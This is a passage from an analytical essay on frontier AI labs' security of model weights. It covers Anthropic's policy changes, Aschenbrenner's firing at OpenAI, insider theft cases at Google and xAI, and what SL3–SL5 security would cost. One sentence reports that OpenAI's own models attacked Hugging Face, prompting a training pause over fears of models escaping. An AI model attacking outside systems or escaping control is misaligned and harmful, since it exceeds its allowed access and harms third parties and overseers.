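Habryka, who had accused Anthropic of breaking the old policy, thought that people were right to be angry about the broken promise and that the company was also right to drop it. The policy had been "obviously unworkable," he wrote in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and Anthropic should never have published it. If he was right, the decision to abandon it is weak evidence of what the leaders believed in 2026. The original promise is better evidence of what they believed in 2023, because they made it without establishing whether they could keep it. People who fully expected to keep such a promise would normally have checked what it required. But the early policy was also an experiment in a field with no precedents,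 and the leaders may have sincerely meant to follow it while underestimating how hard that would be.

The industry-wide recommendation is some evidence that Anthropic believes the danger is real. Publishing a standard that it fails to meet exposes Anthropic to criticism, and a company that thought the danger imaginary would have found it easier to delete the standard. This evidence is limited, because a developer that already spends heavily on safety may gain commercially if the law forces its competitors to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

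Shortly afterwards, the company did something similar. On November 30, 2026, it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says the release was delayed, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says the training was. Either would set Anthropic back against its rivals, and it isn't known to have had a binding commitment that required the delay. The delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, so it is better evidence of worry about what the model might do than about who might steal it. Amodei said he could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

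## The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and other criticism from inside the labs

Employees can see how a company's leaders react when somebody tells them their security is bad, which safety frameworks and risk reports leave out. The best-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Lock Down the Labs*. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He complained about security to the company's leaders and then to its board, and in April 2024 OpenAI fired him.

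### The memo, the warning and the firing

Most of the public details come from Aschenbrenner himself, in a June 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. By his account, he wrote a memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, which he didn't describe, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members in response.

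He said he learned within days that leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had "hassled" them about security. Human resources gave him a formal warning. He recalled an HR official telling him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

In spring 2024 a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner how much security artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do anything a human mind can) would need, and whether his team was loyal to OpenAI. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI went through his files and then fired him.

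The Information reported at the time that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the document he was accused of leaking was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice. When he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because his team had already announced a four-year planning horizon. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document and objected to some of his policy discussions with outsiders.

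OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the document would have earned him only a warning if he hadn't already had one over the memo, so he doesn't claim he was fired for the memo alone. OpenAI might sincerely regard the document as the cause and the earlier warning as a routine reason for a harsher penalty. Its statement mentions his concerns but not his decision to take them to the board. In *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, written before that statement,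 Mowshowitz read the episode as retaliation against a whistleblower, but cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side.

### The break-in of early 2023

The spokesperson's denial appeared in a story about an earlier hack at OpenAI, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to two people familiar with the incident, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore took the kind of information that counts as algorithmic secrets, not model weights.

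Executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. The decision not to tell the FBI is some evidence that they weren't very worried about foreign governments, since intelligence services sometimes work through private hackers and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether this was one of them. That same year, Altman signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

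The Times linked this break-in to Aschenbrenner's memo and wrote that he had alluded to the break-in in his interview with Patel, but he probably meant a different incident. He told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff," the date when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after they start. If his came after the usual year, he joined no earlier than about April 2023, so he can't have written a memo at OpenAI a few weeks before a break-in early that year. A footnote to the transcript also withdraws an earlier link because the linked item was not the incident he meant, but it doesn't identify the item. If there were two incidents, the details of only one are public.

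### Why OpenAI might have fired him

The HR official's remark, if Aschenbrenner remembers it correctly, is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders didn't take theft by states seriously, but it may be weak evidence of the chief executive's views on espionage. As The Star notes, American law also stops OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, so an HR department might have had legal reasons to be nervous about a memo on Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner's broader complaint to Patel matters more. He said leaders told him that security was their number one priority, but didn't prioritize it when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs.

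The leaders may instead have taken the threat seriously but resented him for sharing the memo with the board. This explanation fits his own account best, since the first leaders to read the memo mostly called it helpful and the trouble started when board members saw it. Relations between Altman and the board broke down that November, and in such a company a memo to directors can look like a move in a power struggle, whatever its subject. We can infer little from such resentment about how seriously the leaders took espionage, although a leader who was really afraid of spies had a good reason to overlook the breach of etiquette.

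The document may also have been the real reason for the firing. OpenAI fired Izmailov for alleged leaking at the same time, and he isn't known to have written a security memo. A company that fears espionage should be strict about what its staff send to outsiders, and Aschenbrenner was arguing for more secrecy. If so, the firing would be weak evidence that the leaders did care about theft. This explanation is harder to accept because, by Aschenbrenner's account, the document contained almost nothing worth stealing.

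Colleagues have also questioned how careful he was. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) cites two people who said they heard him at a holiday party telling the head of another AI company how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the company head both denied it, and Goldman reports that it had nothing to do with the firing. Even if the story is true, it doesn't make the memo wrong.

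OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle this. The written warning would show whether the company objected to what the memo said or to who received it. Security budgets and repair records from late 2023 would show whether leaders were fixing the problems he listed while they reprimanded him. If they were, that would suggest they resented the criticism rather than that they were indifferent to security. And if other employees had sent similar documents to outside researchers without punishment, the leak would look like a pretext for dismissing him.

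Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI really believed it was building AGI, and cited a report that Altman wanted to raise $7 trillion for chips, which would make no sense otherwise. He said people were bothered that the company didn't take some implications of this belief seriously, including the need to keep secrets from China. A leader can be sure that AI will be enormously powerful and still give little thought to who might steal it, so weak security is better evidence of that neglect than of disbelief in AI's power.

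### OpenAI tightens its security

OpenAI later adopted some of what Aschenbrenner had wanted. The Financial Times, citing people close to OpenAI, reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

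According to The Decoder, the changes included keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, partly to protect the weights. OpenAI also added biometric access controls and stricter entry rules at data centers. It used "information tenting," which meant employees could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. One such project was o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, so the company must have had some of these measures in place within months of firing Aschenbrenner.

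These changes support his factual complaint, because a company that introduces such basic controls in 2024 and 2025 presumably lacked them, or had weaker ones, in 2023. They are weaker evidence of why the leaders had waited. By 2025 OpenAI was valued at about $300 billion, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had just shown how quickly it could catch up, so OpenAI itself had much more to lose from a theft. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which offline systems and biometric locks do nothing to prevent, so the company seems to have taken DeepSeek's success as a warning about Chinese competition in general. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a spokesperson said the company was not responding to any particular breach and was "investing heavily" in security.

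The 2024 start is harder to explain by DeepSeek's success. That year OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and to a new safety and security committee. The company may have accepted the memo's argument after dismissing its author, or it may have reacted to the bad publicity. OpenAI made further changes in August 2026, when it announced new security protocols and said it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). These changes followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models, so they are evidence of concern about models escaping, and only indirectly of concern about theft.

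### What other insiders have said

William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, gave the most specific public testimony about weights. He told a US Senate committee in writing that there were long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024). He didn't say that anyone had done so.

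The number of engineers matters because a state needs to recruit only one. Suppose 300 people could take the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of agreeing to do so for a foreign government, for money or under threat. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is about 26% a year. With 30 people, it would be about 3%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a flaw of the kind Saunders described would be serious even at a company full of honest people.

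Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. According to TechTarget, he blamed incentives to deploy quickly, which he said applied to the whole industry. He too was describing competitive pressure more than insincerity.

Gladstone AI, the firm behind *America's Superintelligence Project*, has collected accounts from people in and around the industry. Its researchers spent a year on that report and toured a big technology company's data center with former special forces personnel who specialize in cyberespionage. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, national security officials and data center operators told the researchers that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center. The stolen material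 could have been weights, algorithmic secrets or something less important. Gladstone redacted parts of the public version and randomized the length of the redactions, so outsiders can check little of it.

During an earlier investigation, an insider told Gladstone that a security official at an AI lab had told an employee the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft. Gladstone's co-founder Edouard Harris relayed the story to The Washington Times (2024). It is the most direct evidence of indifference that any of these witnesses offer, but it passed through several people before it reached print, and the lab and the official are anonymous. Even if the story is accurate, it gives one official's opinion, which the lab's leaders may not have shared.

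### Who speaks up, and why

Public critics aren't representative of employees. People who think their company's security is fine have no reason to testify about it, and those who resign over safety were probably already more worried than their colleagues. But critics also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, said he stood to lose his vested equity within 60 days unless he signed an agreement never to criticize the company. When 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter in June 2024 asking for protection for people who raise concerns about risk, the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The small number of public critics therefore can't show whether most staff agreed with them.

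This affects some claims much more than others. If Saunders described the flaws in access controls accurately, they existed even if his colleagues were satisfied with the controls. Claims about attitudes, such as whether leaders cared, depend much more on whom a witness dealt with and how those dealings ended.

Companies reasonably worry about employees disclosing confidential information. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that the letter would in effect let safety staff reveal it on their own judgment, and that product teams would stop including them in sensitive discussions. A similar conflict arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over handling sensitive information. The risk of disclosure is a weaker argument against employees going to the board, whose members are responsible for the company and entitled to know about its security.

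Aschenbrenner's motives are mixed. He told Patel that he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it, which suggests he was sincere. But he gave the interview as he was launching an investment fund on the premise that AGI would arrive soon and be immensely valuable, and a founder making that pitch benefits from being free to talk. By July 2026 the fund had reached $45 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it then nearly collapsed, and survived with $10 billion and a stake in Anthropic. His bride was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are a good reason to discount what he says now about Anthropic or its rivals, but they can't explain a memo he wrote in 2023, before the fund existed.

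The people who defended the companies had a stake in the matter too. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told The New York Times in 2024 that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. His job left him little room to say otherwise, and he gave no figures.

A remark by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in the same story is more useful because it indicates how much harm a leader expected from a theft. Asked whether it could be hugely harmful to society if someone else had Anthropic's latest technology, she answered, "No, probably not," and called the idea that it might help a bad actor later "really speculative." A leader who thought this in 2024 could accept weak security and still expect later models to be dangerous. Anthropic could no longer justify weak security this way after May 2025, when it released a model that it thought might help people make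 biological weapons.

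## Insider theft cases at Google, xAI and other developers

William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its best models. The AI company employees who have been taken to court took, or are accused of taking, other things, mainly chip designs and source code. Their cases still show how well a developer's ordinary controls work against a dishonest employee, a threat that SL3 is the lowest security level to cover.

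### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files when they first charged him and more than 1,000 a year later. Their full count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

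The trade secrets in the charges concerned Google's custom AI chips, the machines that house them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, so Ding couldn't have used the secrets to run Google's models, but they could have saved him time in building a data center to train new ones. Prosecutors told the jury that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

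Ding planned to use the material he uploaded. Less than a month after his first upload, the head of a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document in which the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

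Google had many of the expected controls, including logs of file transfers, limits on network access for staff traveling in China, and a system meant to detect confidential data leaving its network. Ding evaded that system by copying the contents of files into a notes program and uploading them as new documents, according to the Justice Department in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The logs still recorded his uploads, but nobody acted on them.

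In December 2023 Google caught Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google seems to have taken no further action at that point. Around December 29, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, it searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

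Prosecutors said that Google let only employees whose work related to the trade secrets see them. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that, according to the defense, more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents at issue. Each side had a motive to exaggerate, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but security measures can meet that legal standard and still fall far short of SL3.

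On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

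On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof to a criminal standard, so they don't undo the judge's finding about the Chinese government. A jury found that Ding stole the files, but nobody has proved that a state was involved. According to The Wire China, prosecutors also offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anybody.

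### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was among its first 20 or so engineers and had access to components across the whole of its technology. On July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present, and that he also admitted trying to hide it.

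The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the material as xAI's entire source code base. Such code can reveal how a company trains and runs its models, so the alleged theft is closer to a theft of algorithmic secrets than of weights. xAI mentioned that "foreign entities" could use the data, but the rival it worried about was OpenAI.

xAI said its routine security monitoring detected the copying on August 11, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. That was 17 days after the alleged theft and ten days after Li's last day at work. The monitoring worked, but too late to keep the files inside the company. Among its protections xAI listed background checks, security training and encrypted laptops, none of which stops an authorized user from copying what is on the laptop. If its account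 is right, it either had no control that would have blocked the transfer or had one that Li got around.

A court temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring away eight employees as part of a scheme to get xAI's secrets. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device before moving to OpenAI.

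Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, and in June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile it. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so. xAI appealed and filed its opening brief on August 24, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

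These rulings concern OpenAI's conduct and don't settle whether Li or Fraiture took anything, so both thefts remain allegations. The evidence against Li sounds stronger because of the written confession, though xAI is the source for the confession.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two leaks that RAND discussed did involve weights, but neither was a theft by the developer's own staff. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks someone, presumably one of those researchers, had put them online for anyone to download. After a Mistral model appeared online in early 2024, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

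In both cases the developer had chosen to let copies of the weights leave its control and had to trust everyone who received one. Even SL2 calls for keeping weights on servers. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how well either company could guard a model it wanted to keep, but better evidence that neither was very afraid of what strangers might do with the leaked model. A few months later, Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

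### What a caught thief reveals about a company

Google should have stopped Ding even if, as developers often say when their security is criticized, nobody can reliably stop a top intelligence service. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." It still went unnoticed for 19 months, despite Google's long experience of state hackers. Checking an employee's past transfers after catching one suspicious upload doesn't require national security expertise.

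The Ding case is better evidence of how Google protected its technical secrets than of how it protected the weights of its Gemini models, which may have been harder for him to take. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte model, so the theft of a model that size should be much easier to notice. Engineers also have to read design documents to do their jobs, and anyone who can read a document can copy it somehow. But they can work with a model through software that never gives them the file, a measure RAND recommends for SL3.

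The Ding case is also old evidence. Ding started copying files in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before Demis Hassabis signed the statement on AI extinction risk. Hassabis ran DeepMind, and Ding worked on Google's data centers, so there is little reason to think Hassabis controlled the security that failed. To use the case against him, a critic would need to show that Google left similar gaps around its models after 2023.

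The xAI case is more recent. xAI's safety framework that year aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. If the allegations are true, Li was such an actor, had broad access, and got the code out of the company. xAI may have guarded its weights more strictly than its code. But if it took xAI 17 days to find out that its code was gone, it should at least check whether the weights could have been taken the same way.

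Employees also steal from companies whose technology is widely understood to be dangerous. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, according to the Department of Justice. He was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Ji Wang, a fiber laser specialist in New York, stole defense research in the hope of starting a business in China, as the department reported in *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*. Like the Soviet thefts from Los Alamos, these cases do not show that the employers thought the technology was harmless.

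The number of people who could have committed a theft is better evidence of what leaders believe, because the company controls that number. Google had ordinary reasons to share chip documents widely, since many teams build on those chips. A developer would find it much harder to reconcile warnings of catastrophe with giving thousands of people the ability to copy its weights.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Ding gave himself away by pitching his company at a public event, and Li was leaving for a competitor. A trained spy would probably have been more discreet, so it is not very reassuring that no court has found a state behind either case. The cases suggest that detection is unreliable even when the thief is careless, so it is more likely that other thefts have gone unnoticed.

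Even a company that discovers a theft may never learn who benefited. According to the Beck Reed Riden analysis, developers don't fully understand how their own models work, so a victim would struggle to show that a stolen file had shaped a rival's model. In an older dispute over self-driving cars, a court relied partly on the rival's implausibly fast progress. Speed is weaker evidence in AI, where most of the leading companies are improving quickly.

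A lawsuit also doesn't show that a company fears catastrophe. xAI complained that its secrets could save competitors billions of dollars and disrupt its plans for expansion. A leader terrified of misuse might have filed much the same complaint, since trade secret law protects information for its economic value. Companies can also use lawsuits to hurt rivals. When xAI asked to pause the OpenAI case for six months to investigate, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge refused the pause. A company that never sues may have had no thefts, or may prefer to deal with them quietly.

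The first charges against Ding became public in March 2024, giving developers fair warning about insiders. Fourteen months later, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard has to stop. That exclusion could well cover an engineer who, like Ding, writes software for the machines that run the models.

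## Whether weak security shows inability rather than disbelief

Google could probably have caught Linwei Ding much earlier by checking its own logs. An intelligence service is a far harder opponent, and AI companies defend their weak security mainly by arguing that they can't stop one, however much they fear what it would do with their models. If that is true, weak security reveals very little about what their leaders believe. The argument combines several claims, about technology, speed, competition, timing and dependence on government, and some of them excuse much more than others.

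### What money can't buy

The strength of the attackers SL5 is meant to stop helps explain why RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND compares a top-priority state operation to 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. A rich AI company could match the budget, but not the state's power to intercept communications or the access and infrastructure it has built up over decades.

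The models that customers use are the hardest to protect, because every data center that answers customer requests needs an online copy of the weights. US government agencies have used Claude on classified networks, so a developer can run a copy in a heavily guarded setting. But securing that copy doesn't protect the others, and a thief can get the weights by stealing any one of them.

A company has a weaker case for saying it can't secure a model kept for internal research. Such a model has no outside customers, so the company could hold a few copies on an isolated network. Anthropic's staff, for example, use the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, and isolating it would cut it off from the systems they normally work on. That would be a serious inconvenience, but the company could choose to accept it.

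In a plan for a national sprint to SL5, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Nevo warns that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against the most capable states. A company might still be able to defend a model better by using it less. The plan would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones, so a developer might be able to guard a finished research model years before it can guard the training of the next one.

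### The price in speed

Mehta notes that the measures Brianna Rosen listed for the Financial Times would all slow a company down. On an isolated network, a researcher can't download a new software library or use an outside service. Under stricter supply-chain controls, the company has to wait for approved hardware while competitors install whatever arrives first. If fewer employees can work directly with the weights, the others need special tools or have to ask a colleague to run their experiments.

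Estimates of the total burden of securing model weights vary widely. One claim in the debate over version 3 of Anthropic's policy was that keeping the weights only on servers that could withstand a state would halt frontier training for months, if not years, while the company built the infrastructure. Anthropic has built prototype environments to measure the effect on productivity, and those results would be more useful than guesses.

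The size of the slowdown matters because leads in AI are short. A control that makes research 5% slower delays a company by about 18 days over a year, while one that halves the pace delays it by six months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would keep most of its lead after the shorter delay but fall behind after the longer one. It can therefore reasonably cite speed as a reason not to isolate everything, but speed is a weak excuse for letting 500 people copy the weights when 50 would do.

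A leader who refuses expensive security measures may sincerely think that the world is safer with their company in front. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would also refuse them, because moving faster makes money. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether a leader believes the models are dangerous.

### Four developers with equally good models

Securing its weights can also look pointless to a company whose rivals have equally good models and weaker security. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and each independently has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen over the next few years. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, that chance falls only to about 69%.

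The developer has removed two-thirds of its own risk, but everyone else is only about 7 percentage points safer. If it had been the only company with such a model, the same work would have made them 20 points safer. The benefit changes as more of the four improve their security:

| Developers that cut their risk to 10% | Chance that a thief gets at least one model | Improvement from the last to join |
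|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – |
| One | 69% | 7 points |
| Two | 60% | 9 points |
| Three | 49% | 11 points |
| Four | 34% | 15 points |

Each company's security does more good once the others have improved theirs. A leader could therefore be sincere both in refusing to go first and in wanting a law that makes all four companies act. A leader who refuses to go first and also opposes such a law can't use this excuse, though they might have other objections to the law.

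The example makes simplifications, and correcting them could strengthen or weaken the excuse for poor security. If spies go to the weakest of the four, an improvement by one of the others may achieve nothing. But the example also treats a second theft as harmless, when another thief might be more reckless than the first. It also assumes that the four have equally capable models. A developer that is clearly ahead is in the position of the lone company, so its rivals' bad security doesn't excuse its own.

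Distillation weakens the case for securing the weights a little further. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that six China-based companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). A state that can get a decent imitation this way gains less from stealing the original, though it would still gain a lot from stealing an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

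### Why Anthropic won't promise it alone

In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it had restructured its policy instead of promising such demanding security on its own. It had expected that when models reached capability thresholds, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade governments and competitors to act together. In practice, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

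The company also blamed politics, saying that Washington had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth and had made little progress on safety. It warned that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible."

The first two reasons explain why Anthropic expected to be acting alone, but they don't show that it couldn't protect its own weights. The RAND quotation describes SL5, a higher level than the rough SL4 that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic used it only to illustrate the scale of the challenge. SL4 may well be too costly for one company in a race, but that is a judgment about priorities, and outsiders can't assess it without seeing the costs. Anthropic did report that it had met its existing ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost.

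Anthropic deserves some credit for how it handled this. It could have kept its promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have tempted a company that cared only about appearances. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. But admitting the problem also benefited Anthropic, because the company no longer had to pause if it fell short.

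Anthropic has also made the appeal to competition easier to check. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company may conclude that the risk from the whole industry is high and still go ahead, partly because its rivals pose similar risks anyway. It must then publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it did to warn policymakers. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

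Under the policy, Anthropic would set the security standard by the strongest plausible attackers that aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Developers or states inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so a reliable agreement with a rival state could replace some security measures. Nobody has such an agreement yet. For now, this is a reason to pursue one, not to postpone security measures.

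### Models that may not need guarding yet

A leader can expect catastrophe from AI without thinking that today's models could cause it. Someone who thinks serious danger will begin with models that automate AI research might accept the theft of a current model as a commercial loss. Safety frameworks often follow this logic. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, links state-level security to models that can automate AI research or provide more advanced help with weapons. Anthropic likewise says it may face the world's best-resourced attackers "at some point in the future."

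A company that believes the dangerous models are still to come has a respectable reason for modest security today, but not every company can make this argument. OpenAI can't easily make it, because it has already given two of its models its highest rating for cyber capability. Anthropic could make it more easily for its older models than for Model 2.

Even if a leader is prepared to lose the current model, its theft could make it easier to steal a later one they want to protect. The intruder may leave a hidden way back in, or learn which employees and suppliers to target next time.

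The timing argument also implies that companies should already be preparing, because SL5 takes years to build. A company that says "not yet" but has no site, hardware plan or trained staff for SL5 isn't behaving as though it expects to build models that need it. IFP warns that if national security depended tomorrow on keeping capable states out of these systems, the United States would still be years away from doing so.

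### What only a government can supply

Companies can hire guards and good engineers, but they can't buy classified intelligence about who is trying to steal their model weights. Rosen wants the government to share that intelligence, and IFP's proposal would speed up security clearances so that more company staff could receive it.

Companies also lack a government's powers to vet staff. They can check references and criminal records, but employment laws limit whom they can turn away. IFP suggests that Congress may need to change those laws for sensitive AI jobs, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. It also wants the government to release or license hardware anti-tampering technology, some of which officials have withheld because it is sensitive.

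The proposal includes tests that no commercial firm could run. Four times a year, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The most expensive part of the proposal is a full-scale SL5 data center, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and companies would help run it, much as contractors do at the national laboratories.

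IFP calls the goal "optionality." The program would develop the tools over two or three years without requiring companies to use all of them at once, so preparing wouldn't slow AI development. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data center. If this is right, a leader who is worried about losing speed has no good reason to oppose the preparation.

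A government can also force companies to protect themselves. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to sketch four options for AI. Congress could impose binding standards. The researchers rated this option highest for security and likely compliance, but it would burden companies most. The government could instead demand good security only from developers that sell to it, or the industry could certify its own members. The lightest option, which they rated low for both security and compliance, is self-regulation with some government help, such as shared intelligence, official penetration tests and access to vetting programs.

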